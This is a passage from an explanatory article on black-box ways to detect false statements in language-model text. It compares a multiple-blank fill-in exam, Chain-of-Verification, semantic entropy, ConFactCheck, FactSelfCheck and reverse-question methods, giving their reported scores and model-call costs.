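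After the first stage, they planted 346 false figures in answers to 140 questions. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims at every stage, without access to the filings. It detected 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the final report. A second checker, a program that compared numbers with the true figures, also found fewer at later stages. Both checkers missed the same 23.7% of the planted errors in the final report.

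In one illustration, an analyst uses a false cost of $71.2 billion for Boeing to calculate an 8.3% increase, which a writer then describes as "significant cost headwinds." A reviewer approves the report because its statements are consistent with each other. Blanking out the $71.2 billion would be a poor test of such a report, because a model could calculate the false figure from the percentage and the previous year's cost if both were still visible.

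Some of the fall in detection may have occurred because the writer left out planted figures, so the checker couldn't find them. In another experiment by Singh and Pawar, with a different model and no checks between stages, only 60.7% of the planted figures were still in the final report. The 23.7% therefore probably includes some errors that had disappeared. The study covered only finance and only planted errors, most of them changes of 15% to 40%, and it didn't test fill-in-the-blank probes.

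## Hiding many details at once and correcting for earlier errors

A single-blank probe leaves every earlier mention of a false detail visible, so an obvious remedy is to hide all the mentions at once. Munakata and colleagues at Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, designed their multiple-blank exam mainly to keep the model from changing the storyline, since it can't move on to another subject while filling gaps in a fixed text. They also added two corrections, absent from the single-blank probe, for early errors that lead to later ones.

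### Setting and marking the exam

In their experiments, GPT-3.5 carried out each step under different instructions:

1. To set the exam, GPT-3.5 reads the whole text and lists the dates, places, numbers and names in each sentence, along with the type of each. A program replaces them with labels such as "$year_11". The instructions exclude words such as "beautiful", for which there is no single right answer.
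2. To sit the exam, GPT-3.5 fills in all the blanks and returns the completed text. It does this five times at temperature 0.5, which makes its answers vary less than they would at 1.0 but helps it follow the instructions.
3. To mark the exam, GPT-3.5 compares each original sentence with the five new versions, at temperature 0. It gives each version a mark m from 0 (complete contradiction) to 100 (complete agreement).

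With N answers, the score of sentence i is

H(i) = 1 − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / (100 × N)

so a higher score means that the sentence is more likely to be false.

Munakata and colleagues report the marks that five answers got for one sentence about Bryan McClendon, an American football coach: "In 2012, he returned to Georgia as the running backs coach." Two answers repeated it exactly and got 100 each. Two called him the wide receivers coach and got 0. The fifth had the right job but wrote "the University of Georgia" instead of "Georgia" and got 75. The marks add up to 275 out of 500, and the score is the share of marks lost, so the sentence scores 0.45. It would have scored 0.40 if the marker had ignored the harmless change of name.

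For Hisashi Iwakuma, the baseball pitcher from the first section, the false sentence about the Tokyo Yakult Swallows scores 1.00 because every answer got a mark of 0. The true sentence about his All-Star selections and Sawamura Award scores 0.33 because the average mark was 67. Unlike SelfCheckGPT, the exam always produces a version of the same sentence to compare.

The labels also prevent some useless answers. Without one, a model could complete "He was born in ___" with a town instead of a year, which wouldn't help check whether the stated year was right.

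However, each mark covers a whole sentence. The opening sentence about McClendon contains six blanks. If a model repeats each true detail with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it repeats all six only 53% of the time. A true sentence with many details will therefore tend to score higher than a true sentence with one, and the score doesn't show which detail changed.

### What changes when every mention is hidden

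Suppose the biography of the chemist from the last section wrongly says three times that she was born in Lyon. In a single-blank probe with a sampled refill, the first mention has a 70% chance of a conflict and the other two have a 3% chance each. If the exam hides all three mentions, the model has to choose a birthplace at the first blank and will nearly always repeat it at the others, so each mention has about a 70% chance of a conflict.

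This method can fail when the model's early answers lead the model to repeat the same false story. In the other 30% of cases, it writes the false birthplace, "Lyon", in the first blank and fills the later blanks to match, so three matches in one completed exam are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Giving the model the exam five times helps when it is unsure, since all five attempts begin with "Lyon" only 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But if the model gives the false birthplace with probability 0.8, all five begin with it 33% of the time.

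Munakata and colleagues give an example of a text in which one early error makes everything after it wrong. Stan Heal was an Australian rules footballer, but the text opens by calling him an American former professional basketball player. It then describes him being selected by the Minneapolis Lakers, playing eleven seasons in the National Basketball Association and coaching the Detroit Pistons.

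The paper doesn't include an exam for this text, but its instructions indicate what one would probably look like. The exam would hide the teams, years and numbers, while ordinary words such as "guard" and "points per game" would still point to basketball. One sentence says Heal was on the St. Louis Hawks' 1958 championship team. If the model filled in the Hawks again, it would probably also fill in 1958, the only year they won the title while based in St. Louis. The marker would see a match on both details, although Heal never played for the team.

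### What the exam leaves in view

Some visible words directly reveal an answer. The Iwakuma exam leaves "(NPB)" in the text, which identifies the league as Nippon Professional Baseball. That league has only twelve clubs, so a model has few options when guessing his team.

The exam also leaves visible any detail that comes before the subject of its sentence. Munakata and colleagues adopted this rule to keep the model on the same topic. But four of the eleven sentences about McClendon begin with a year, as in "In 2012, he returned". The exam can't test those years, and the model can use them to date the events around them. If the chemist's biography contained a sentence starting "Born in Lyon, she", the model would see her birthplace while filling in every other blank.

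Verbs can also introduce false premises. In one completed exam, GPT-3.5 wrote that McClendon coached at the University of Georgia from 2009 to 2015. In the next sentence, he returns there in 2012, because "returned" was part of the fixed wording. The marker compares one sentence at a time, so it can't detect that the two sentences conflict.

Errors in setting the exam can make a true sentence look false. The original text calls McClendon a "four-year letterman" (a student who has earned a school award in sport) and a starter at wide receiver. GPT-3.5 wrongly labelled "letterman" as a position. When it later filled in the blanks, it called him a "four-year wide receiver" and a starter at quarterback. Yet it had correctly called him a wide receiver in a passage it wrote freely.

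The instructions may have contributed to this mistake, because they require a different value for every label. The model had to give a different position for the second label after using "wide receiver" for the first. The rule also causes trouble when one thing has two names. The program gave "University of Georgia" and "Georgia" separate labels, so following the rule would have meant naming a different university for one of them. In the printed example, GPT-3.5 broke the rule and wrote "University of Georgia" for both. It also filled a single label with Oregon in one sentence and Georgia in another.

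### Asking about each sentence separately

The first correction, Direct Question, removes the influence of the surrounding text. GPT-3.5 receives the original request, such as "This is a Wikipedia passage about Bryan McClendon", with one sentence from the passage, and answers whether the claim is true. This builds on the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models often reject their own false claims in a new session. The request makes clear who "he" is, but a phrase such as "that season" may still refer to a sentence the model wasn't given.

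The Direct Question score is 1 minus the probability of "Yes". GPT-3.5's API supplied that probability, so this part of the experiment was not strictly a black-box test. When only the text of the answer is available, "Yes" scores 0 and "No" scores 1.

The program multiplies this score by 0.2, adds it to the exam score and caps the total at 1. McClendon's 2012 sentence would rise from its exam score of 0.45 to 0.47 if the probability of "Yes" were 0.9, and to 0.63 if it were 0.1. The low weight seems sensible, since the experiments by Kadotani and colleagues showed that models tend to approve false sentences when asked directly.

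### Adding earlier scores to later sentences

The other addition, Snowballing Correction, requires no further questions. It raises a sentence's score according to the scores of the sentences before it. For a text of n sentences,

corrected score of sentence i = H(i) + (1/n) × max(0, H(1) + … + H(i−1) − 0.1)

again with a cap of 1. The 0.1 keeps very low earlier scores from having any effect. In a text of five sentences, the correction works like this:

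| Sentence | Score before | Sum of earlier scores | Addition | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.70 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The correction raises the third sentence's score from 0.20 to 0.46 because of an assumption about its position, without any new evidence about the sentence itself. It treats a sentence the same way whether or not it depends on an earlier error.

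The correction therefore penalises true sentences that follow false ones. If Iwakuma's biography had five sentences, the false sentence about the Swallows would by itself raise the score of the true one after it from 0.33 to 0.51. The amount added also never decreases from one sentence to the next. In the table, sentence 4 has the lowest initial score but gets the second-largest addition.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether errors spread in this way. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people, split them into short factual statements, and checked each statement against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google search results. They then calculated how strongly an error in one statement predicted an error a given number of statements later.

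The correlation between adjacent statements was about 0.1, and between statements further apart it was close to zero. A correlation of 0.1 means that the error rate is roughly 10 percentage points higher after a false statement than after a true one. Chakrabarti's figure for most of the Qwen3 models was about 20 points. Snowballing Correction gives every earlier sentence the same weight, however far back it is, which these results don't support.

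Zhao and colleagues also planted errors. They changed the opening sentence of a biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from both versions. With the false opening, the share of true statements in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. The share across all the text after the opening rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

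However, a wrong birth date has little effect on later sentences, whereas turning a footballer into a basketball player affects nearly all of them. Also, 83% of the statements in the altered openings were still correct. The experiment shows that an ordinary factual error does little damage in GPT-4o's biographies, but it doesn't rule out cases like Stan Heal's.

The share of true statements in GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned reliably. They found that the share of true statements was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points lower in 400 words on a single topic, such as a person's early life, than in 400 words divided between two topics. If they are right, later sentences are slightly more likely to be false even when the earlier ones are true, and a correction that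 depends on earlier errors misses this.

### The GPT-3 biographies

Munakata and colleagues tested the exam on the GPT-3 biographies that Manakul and colleagues had collected for SelfCheckGPT. These passages averaged 185 tokens and covered 238 people from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. Manakul and colleagues chose the people at random from the longest fifth of the articles to avoid very obscure subjects.

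The labels involve some judgement. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and where they disagreed, the more severe label was used. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.75 on whether a sentence was accurate and 0.60 when they also had to distinguish partly wrong sentences from entirely wrong ones.

Munakata and colleagues excluded two passages in which the sentence splitter had cut a name in half. The remaining 236 passages contained 1,893 sentences, and about 73% of those sentences were false.

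The false sentences were very unevenly spread across passages. In 32 of the original 238 passages, annotators marked every sentence, 276 in total, as entirely wrong. A method that raises a sentence's score because its neighbours look false will do well on such passages, whatever caused the errors. For example, GPT-3 may have had no information about the person. An improvement from Snowballing Correction on this dataset is therefore not evidence that one error caused another.

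GPT-3 wrote the passages but GPT-3.5 took the exam, so the set-up is also not a true self-test. A conflict still means that one of the two answers is false, but GPT-3.5 may have learned facts that GPT-3 hadn't, and so could expose errors that GPT-3 would have repeated in every exam.

### How the exam compares with SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT had the same advantage in the main comparison, because GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged its five regenerated passages. The table gives the AUROC for separating false sentences from true ones and the AUC-PR for finding the true ones. Guessing would score 0.5 on AUROC and about 27 on AUC-PR.

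| Method | AUROC | AUC-PR, true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.779 | 67.26 |
| Exam | 0.811 | 66.40 |
| SelfCheckGPT + Direct Question | 0.810 | 60.77 |
| Exam + Direct Question | 0.820 | 68.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT + Snowballing Correction | 0.825 | 66.97 |
| Exam + Snowballing Correction | 0.829 | 70.02 |
| SelfCheckGPT + both additions | 0.831 | 65.75 |
| Exam + both additions | 0.829 | 71.25 |
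| Exam + SelfCheckGPT + Snowballing Correction | 0.872 | 75.45 |

The exam alone had an AUROC about 0.03 higher than SelfCheckGPT's. When SelfCheckGPT used passages regenerated by GPT-3 itself instead of GPT-3.5, its AUROC reached 0.789, which narrows the gap to about 0.02. The exam was slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT at finding true sentences.

The two additions raised the exam's AUROC to 0.829 and SelfCheckGPT's to 0.831. Asking GPT-3.5 about each sentence brought SelfCheckGPT level with the exam. So most of the full system's apparent advantage over plain SelfCheckGPT doesn't depend on the blanks.

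Small differences in this table mean little. Munakata and colleagues ran each method once, on about 1,400 false sentences and 500 true ones. By a standard formula, the sampling error of each AUROC is around 0.01. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because sentences from the same passage tend to be true or false together.

The exam's clearest advantage is in identifying true sentences when both methods have the additions, where it scored 71.25 against SelfCheckGPT's 65.75. This comparison is also fairer than the one between the plain methods, because plain SelfCheckGPT produces few distinct scores, which inflates its AUC-PR. Direct Question adds a finely graded probability, so part of SelfCheckGPT's drop from 67.26 to 60.77 may come from losing that inflation.

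If the exam prevents storyline changes, it should identify true sentences better, as it did. Munakata and colleagues found further support by comparing the methods' performance in different parts of a passage. When they counted only the sentences from the start to the middle of each passage, the exam alone beat SelfCheckGPT on all five of their measures. Over whole passages, it needed at least one of the additions to do so. They attribute the difference to errors that build up in the original text. Once these errors accumulate, a matching version of a late sentence is no longer a useful comparison.

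Averaging the exam's score with SelfCheckGPT's and then applying Snowballing Correction gave the best results, with an AUROC of 0.872. Adding Direct Question made no real difference (0.869). The combination uses ten generated texts instead of five, and Munakata and colleagues didn't test SelfCheckGPT with ten, but the extra samples are unlikely to explain the whole gain. With 20 passages, the original SelfCheckGPT scored 67.09 at finding true sentences in nearly the same data, compared with 75.45 for the combination.

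The two methods probably complement each other because they fail in different ways. The exam keeps the model on the subject, but the words left visible can lead the model to repeat the original error. Regenerated passages can drift onto another subject, but GPT-3.5 writes them without seeing the original text, so a false story that the exam misses may not appear in them.

The combination even did slightly better than a check against real evidence, in which Manakul and colleagues had a model compare each sentence with the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. That check had an AUC-PR of 73.11 for true sentences, but it is a weak form of fact-checking because one paragraph leaves out most of what is true about a person.

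### The number of model calls

The exam is much cheaper than SelfCheckGPT, because the marker can compare all five versions of a sentence in one call. The procedures imply these numbers for a text of eight sentences:

| Method | Calls to the model |
|---|---|
| Exam, five answers | 1 to set it + 5 to sit it + 8 to mark it = 14 |
| Exam + Direct Question | 14 + 8 = 22 |
| SelfCheckGPT, five passages | 5 to write them + 40 comparisons = 45 |
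| Exam + SelfCheckGPT | 14 + 45 = 59 |
| Single-blank probe, one round of detection | about 13 blanks × 3 = about 38 |

Snowballing Correction is only arithmetic, so it adds no calls. The last row uses 1.6 triples per sentence, the average Mündler and colleagues reported, and one call each for the refill, the explanation and the verdict.

The calls in the exam are also shorter. Each of SelfCheckGPT's 40 comparisons includes a whole passage of 185 tokens, for a total of 7,400 tokens. The exam's marker reads six versions of each sentence, the original and five answers, for a total of about 1,100 tokens. Neither figure includes the instructions, which are long in the exam.

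### What nobody has compared

Munakata and colleagues didn't run the single-blank probe on their biographies. They base their claim that the exam with both additions outperforms it on the figures in the two papers, which come from different texts by different models. Mündler and colleagues mainly measured how well ChatGPT recognised contradictions, while the exam's AUROC measures how well it separates false sentences from true ones. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* later tested the self-contradiction method on the GPT-3 biographies, but its version had no blank, so the result doesn't show whether the exam outperforms the single-blank probe.

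A fair comparison would have the same model check the same text, once with one blank at a time and once with all the blanks together. It would also report results separately for first and repeated mentions. The exam should do better on repeated errors when it hides every occurrence. The single-blank probe could do better where later words reveal an answer, because it keeps those words hidden.

Before the paper came out, Fujitsu (2023) announced a similar technique, which leaves names and other such expressions blank and repeatedly asks a model to supply them. In its press release, Fujitsu reported about 22% better AUROC than methods such as SelfCheckGPT, on data that included the GPT-3 biographies. The gains in the paper's table are much smaller. The exam's 0.811 is 4% above SelfCheckGPT's 0.779, and the best combination is 12% above it. The press release doesn't give the underlying scores,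 so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Fujitsu's user manual *Hallucination Detection Feature* describes a product that also offers this kind of check. The slowest but most detailed of its three options takes a majority vote on the key phrases in each sentence of an answer, such as names and dates. The program then generally rewrites the sentence to agree with the majority, though the manual warns that the result isn't guaranteed to be true. Mündler and colleagues' repair is more cautious because it deletes the disputed detail instead of choosing one version.

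No later published study appears to have tested the exam on newer models or on texts other than these biographies. The benchmark by Li and colleagues doesn't include it among its black-box methods. More recent work has mostly tested facts one at a time instead of hiding many together. *FactSelfCheck* does this, so it avoids the exam's problem of giving one mark to a sentence with six details. *Consistency Is the Key* also aims to use fewer calls, and it compares answers across different models as well as within one.

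## Checking each claim without showing the model its text

The multiple-blank exam hides details but keeps the words around them, and those words can lead the model to the same false answer. A tester can avoid this by turning each detail into a question and asking it in a fresh session, where the model sees none of its earlier text. In the chemist example, a refill had a 70% chance of conflicting with the first mention of Lyon but only a 3% chance with each later one. If the tester instead asks where she was born, using her name, the answer has a 70% chance of conflicting with Lyon, whichever mention the question came from. Three mentions of the birthplace produce the same question, so the tester needs to ask it only once.

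Direct Question, from the last section, also leaves out the rest of the text, but it shows the model the claim and asks whether it is true. Most of the methods below instead ask the model to supply the detail.

### Making a claim stand alone

Most sentences in a biography depend on the ones before them. Suppose the text that wrongly placed the pitcher Hisashi Iwakuma with the Tokyo Yakult Swallows continued, "He joined the team in 2005." A tester could turn this into several questions:

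| Question in a fresh session | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| When did he join the team? | Nobody could answer it |
| When did Hisashi Iwakuma join the team? | It has several right answers, including 2005 for the Golden Eagles and 2012 for the Seattle Mariners |
| When did Hisashi Iwakuma join the Tokyo Yakult Swallows? | It has no right answer, because he never did |
| Which team did Hisashi Iwakuma join in 2005? | It works here, but only because the year is right |

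The third question is the most dangerous because the context that makes it clear also includes the false team. The model may well give a year, and if that year is 2005, the sentence passes without the team being tested. Asking several questions that each hide a different detail reduces this risk, but if the team and the year are both wrong, each question still contains one of the errors.

*Molecular Facts* (2024), a paper on preparing claims for fact-checking, requires a rewritten claim to identify its people and events uniquely when read alone and to add as little information as possible. The paper limits additions because more documents can support a short claim. Self-checking gives another reason to limit them, since every added detail comes from the text being tested and may be false. *DecMetrics* (2025) makes the rewriting a separate step, in which a program resolves the pronouns or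 a language model adds context. Neither method can verify the context it adds.

### Chain-of-Verification with and without the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) most directly tests whether hiding the text helps. In the method, a model drafts an answer, plans questions to check it, answers those questions and then writes a revised answer. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, it answered Chicago and Boston, and the revised list began with other names.

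For the measurements they used Llama 65B, a Meta model, and compared four versions:

- Joint: the model plans and answers the questions in one prompt, with the draft in view.
- Two-step: the model answers all the questions in a second prompt, which leaves out the draft.
- Factored: the model answers each question in a prompt of its own.
- Factored with cross-check: an extra prompt for each question compares the answer with the draft.

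They tried these on 56 requests to name people of a given profession born in a given city, 55 requests to name members of a Wikipedia category (such as Mexican animated horror films), 418 questions with several short answers, and a set of biographies. A program scored the biographies by looking up evidence for each stated fact.

| Version | People by birthplace, precision | Wikipedia categories, precision | Several short answers, F1 | Biographies, facts supported |
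|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, no checking | 17% | 12% | 39% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 46% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 48% | 63.7% |
| Factored with cross-check | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft improved the result on all four tasks, by 2 to 7 percentage points. On three of them, the model had already gained more from answering check questions with the draft in view. The samples are also small. Judging by the published averages, the joint version named about 78 people in the birthplace task and the two-step version about 59, so chance alone could produce a 7-point difference in precision. The improvement across all four tasks is better evidence that hiding the draft helps than any single figure. Answering each question separately, as the factored version does, made no consistent difference.

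The cross-check helped the biographies more than hiding the draft did. Multiplying each score by the average number of facts gives a rough count:

| Version | True facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, no checking | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored with cross-check | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The cross-check removed some more false facts and kept more than one true fact per biography that the factored version had lost. So even with good answers to its questions, the model needed a separate step to compare them properly with the draft.

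That step depends on the question matching the claim. To illustrate the step, Dhuliawala and colleagues use a draft that mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The check question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, the answer is 1836, and they write that the cross-check should detect an inconsistency. Both dates are right, because Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845. The question is about a different event from the claim, so flagging an inconsistency here would be a false alarm.

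About 17% of the entries in the drafted birthplace lists were correct, yet the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual people correctly. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the draft, because recalling one person's birthplace is easier than listing people born in a city. When the model answers a question wrongly about someone who belongs on the list, a true entry looks false. The two-step version cut false entries by 77% and true entries by 36%.

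The form of the question also matters when the draft is hidden. On the Wikipedia categories, open questions led to a precision of 22% and yes-or-no questions to 19% with the draft hidden, while both led to 15% with the draft in view. A yes-or-no question contains the claim, so the model still sees part of the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims phrased this way whether or not they were true.

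*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) applied cross-examination to whole passages, with ChatGPT as both the examiner and the model under examination. The examiner accepted every passage. The transcripts showed that the model under examination was taking its answers from the passage. Yang and colleagues then removed the words "regarding your claim" from the request and restricted the model's access to the earlier conversation. After that, the examiner caught 15.4% of the passages that contained an error, and 75% of those it rejected did contain one. Hiding the text was probably necessary, but the method still missed most of the passages with errors.

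Checking a claim in a fresh session won't expose an error if the model gives the same wrong answer again. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm such answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

### Semantic entropy for whole biographies

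Farquhar and colleagues also used separate questions when they extended semantic entropy to longer texts. Semantic entropy measures how widely answers spread over different meanings. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, then split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers found to be false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer and gave three short answers to each. The researchers computed the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions.

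The prompts for writing the questions and for answering them both include everything GPT-4 had written before the claim, introduced by the words "So far we have written", so this is not a fresh-session test. The earlier text makes clear who "he" is and which team the question means, but it also includes any earlier mention of the same error. If the chemist's biography has already given her birthplace as Lyon, all three new answers to a question about it will be Lyon about 91% of the time (0.97³), and the entropy will be zero. With the text hidden, that would happen only 3% of the time (0.3³).

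Another weakness is that the score treats the original claim as just one answer among four. If all three new answers agree with each other and contradict the claim, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56. The shares and entropy are the same if two new answers support the claim and one contradicts it. Counting conflicts with the claim would distinguish these cases, giving three in the first and one in the second.

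Semantic entropy still had a substantially higher AUROC than two simpler checks, according to a chart in the paper. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other showed it the new answers alongside the original and asked whether the original was true. This second check did slightly better than semantic entropy on one measure, the accuracy of the claims left after rejecting the most suspicious fifth. With only 45 false claims, an AUROC of around 0.8 would have a sampling error of about 0.04, or more if claims about the same person tend to be true or false together.

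Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of error was question writing, because the questions sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim. They ran the question prompt twice for each claim to improve coverage. GPT-4 also often declined to answer, so they gave a question the maximum entropy if more than half of its answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

### Asking about key facts

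ConFactCheck, the method in *Consistency Is the Key*, questions a language model about the names, numbers and other key facts in a text without showing it the text. A program first replaces the pronouns in the text. A small model then writes a question about each fact, using only the sentence the fact came from. The language model answers, and a second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges whether the answer matches the original fact.

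In the paper's example, the text states that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, the model correctly answered 1978, 1986 and 2022, which exposes the error. When asked for the country, it answered Argentina. That question probably listed all three years from the text, so the model may have given the right country even though one year was false.

The question-writing step can produce questions that are too vague without the original text, as the Iwakuma example suggests. For a sentence about a building constructed in 1952 and named after President Eisenhower, the paper gives "Who was the building named after?" as the kind of question that can result. In a fresh session, "the building" could refer to thousands of buildings.

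If the answer matches, ConFactCheck also tests how confident the model was. A statistical test compares the probabilities of the top five candidate tokens with an even spread, and if it can't rule out an even spread, the detail counts as false. This step needs token probabilities, so the full method is not a black-box probe. The AUC-PR scores below, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, show how much the step contributes:

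| Question set | Questions alone | With the confidence test | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| WebQA | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

With Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), the three methods scored within 0.03 of each other on every set. On the GPT-3 biographies, where guessing scores about 0.73, the full method scored 0.86 with Llama and 0.85 with Qwen. SelfCheckGPT scored higher, at 0.92 and 0.90.

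The advantage of ConFactCheck is that it needs fewer model calls. On Natural Questions it used an average of 3.8 calls per answer, one for each detail and one for the judge, while SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples. Checking random words instead of names and numbers changed ConFactCheck's scores by no more than 0.02.

### Comparing facts with new texts

Another way to hide the text is to have the model answer the original request again. *FactSelfCheck* does this 20 times, as SelfCheckGPT does, but it first splits the original text into triples such as (Robert Smith; member of; The Cure). In one version, a language model judges whether each new text supports each triple. In another, which needs less computation, the language model extracts triples from the new texts too, and each original triple's score is the share of new texts that lack it.

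No one has to write a question, so the tester avoids unclear question wording. Splitting text into triples can still lose context. GPT-3 wrote that Kenan Hasagić, a Bosnian footballer, had won the league title with the club Željezničar in 2008 and the national cup in 2009. The program put the titles and the years in separate triples, such as (Željezničar; year of championship; 2008), so the year was no longer tied to the league. *Molecular Facts* calls such a claim "too atomic".

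The Hasagić text also repeats an error. Its first sentence gives Željezničar as his current club, and its second calls Željezničar the hometown club where he started, though he started at FK Rudar. The program scored the club at 0.85 in both sentences, so the first mention didn't make the second look more accurate. But the program had recorded both claims as "current club", so it never tested where he started.

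*FactSelfCheck* reports results for 5,488 triples from the GPT-3 biographies, which GPT-4o labelled as true or false by comparing them with Wikipedia. Each method used the threshold that gave it the best F1:

| Method | False facts flagged | True facts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FactSelfCheck | 95% | 47% |
| SelfCheckGPT, using its sentence scores | 95% | 68% |

Scoring facts separately therefore avoided many false alarms without missing more errors. SelfCheckGPT flagged all four sentences about Hasagić, while FactSelfCheck gave his Bosnian nationality a score of 0. But FactSelfCheck still flagged nearly half of the true facts, which is a lot. Two thirds of the facts were false, which favours a low threshold, and a true fact's score also rises when a new text leaves it out.

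FactSelfCheck loses this advantage when it judges whole sentences. It gives each sentence the highest score among its facts, and its AUC-PR for finding true sentences was 65.55, compared with 74.30 for SelfCheckGPT. This is probably because a long true sentence contains more facts, any of which may get a high score by chance.

### Working back from the answer

All of these methods give the model the subject and ask for details. A tester can also give the model the details and see whether it can recover the subject or the original question.

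*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) tests an answer by having the model reconstruct the question from it. The researchers first give the model example questions with answers, then ask a new question, such as which actors appeared in a certain film. Next they reverse the examples, so that each answer comes before its question, and have the model write the question that fits its own answer. The model does this five times, at rising temperatures. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measures how close the five questions are to the original. If their average similarity is below 0.91, the method classifies the answer as false.

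Yehuda and colleagues tested the reverse method on the casts of 3,000 films and the authors and publication years of 3,000 books. When GPT-3 or one of two Llama 2 models checked its own answers, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.82. This ranged from 0.023 below SelfCheckGPT's AUROC to 0.035 above it. They noticed that SelfCheckGPT's new samples often repeated the original mistake, which is a reason to try a different kind of question even if the average gain is small.

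Yang and colleagues check a passage by having ChatGPT recover its subject. In their better version, ChatGPT turns the passage into a numbered list of features that leaves out the subject's name. In a new request, it names the subject that best fits the list and gives the percentage of features that match. The passage passes if ChatGPT names the original subject and reports a match above 90%.

Both methods give one verdict for the whole text, because only one thing is missing and all the details together are the clues to it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the clues are independent. By Bayes' rule, the odds that they describe subject A rather than subject B are

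odds after the clues = odds before × [P(d₁ | A) / P(d₁ | B)] × [P(d₂ | A) / P(d₂ | B)] × …

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the details. If nine true details each favour the right subject by a factor of 10 and one false detail counts against it by the same factor, the right subject is still ahead by a factor of 100 million. The model recovers the name, and the false detail passes. If it recovers the wrong name, the tester learns that something is wrong but not which detail.

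The published failures fit this explanation. Yehuda and colleagues found that the model still recovered the right film from a cast list with one invented actor. Yang and colleagues' method accepted a passage that gave the National Hockey League 31 teams, after a 32nd had joined. They attribute this to outdated training data, but the rest of the description would identify the league whatever number it gave. Very general answers cause the opposite problem. Many questions can share such an answer, so the model may recover a different question even when its answer was true.

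Yang and colleagues tested their method on 300 ChatGPT passages, 78 of which contained at least one error. It caught 77% of those 78, whereas simply asking ChatGPT whether a passage contained false information caught none. The method also rejected about 29% of the accurate passages, which brought its precision down to 48%. Many of these false alarms occurred because the program required names to match exactly. For example, when the subject was "Maximilian II Emanuel", ChatGPT answered "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria", and the program counted this as a mismatch.

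The reverse question may be most useful for the errors that the multiple-blank exam handles worst, such as the biography that described Stan Heal, an Australian rules footballer, as a basketball player. A model asked to name a player selected by the Minneapolis Lakers who later coached the Detroit Pistons is very unlikely to answer Stan Heal. Neither group reports a test on errors of this kind.

### What each method hides and costs

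The call counts below include calls to get the new answers and to judge them, but not calls to small specialised models. The FactSelfCheck counts are for a passage of eight sentences and 23 facts, about the average in the GPT-3 biographies.

| Method | Hidden from the model as it answers | Still in view | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification, joint | Nothing | The draft and all the questions | 2 per text, including the rewrite |
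| Chain-of-Verification, two-step | The draft | All the questions | 3 per text, including the rewrite |
| Chain-of-Verification, factored with cross-check | The draft and the other questions | Details in the question | 2 per question, plus 2 per text |
| Farquhar and colleagues | The claim and the text after it | All the text before the claim | 20 per claim, plus 1 per text |
| ConFactCheck | The text | Details in the question | About 1.4 per fact |
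| FactSelfCheck, judging each new text | The text | The original request | About 21 per fact |
| FactSelfCheck, counting triples | The text | The original request | About 2 per fact |
| InterrogateLLM | The question | The whole answer | 5 per answer |
| Yang and colleagues | The subject's name | All the other details | 2 per passage |

Calls also differ in length. Farquhar and colleagues' 20 prompts per claim all include the text so far, whereas ConFactCheck sends a single question.

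Yang and colleagues suggest using their low-compute verdict on a passage to decide whether to search for outside evidence. A tester could also use it to decide which passages to check more closely, with a question about every fact. On their 300 passages, this would have reduced the number needing the closer check to about 125, but it would have skipped 18 of the 78 passages with errors.

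## Errors the model gives every time it is asked

A model may fill a blank with the same false statement again for two reasons. The text around the blank may lead the model to repeat it, as in the biography that calls a chemist "Lyon-born". In that case, asking a question in a fresh session will often produce a different answer. The model may also give the same false answer whatever text comes before the question, perhaps because it learned the mistake in training.

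| Statement in the text | Refill with the text in view | Question in a fresh session |
|---|---|---|
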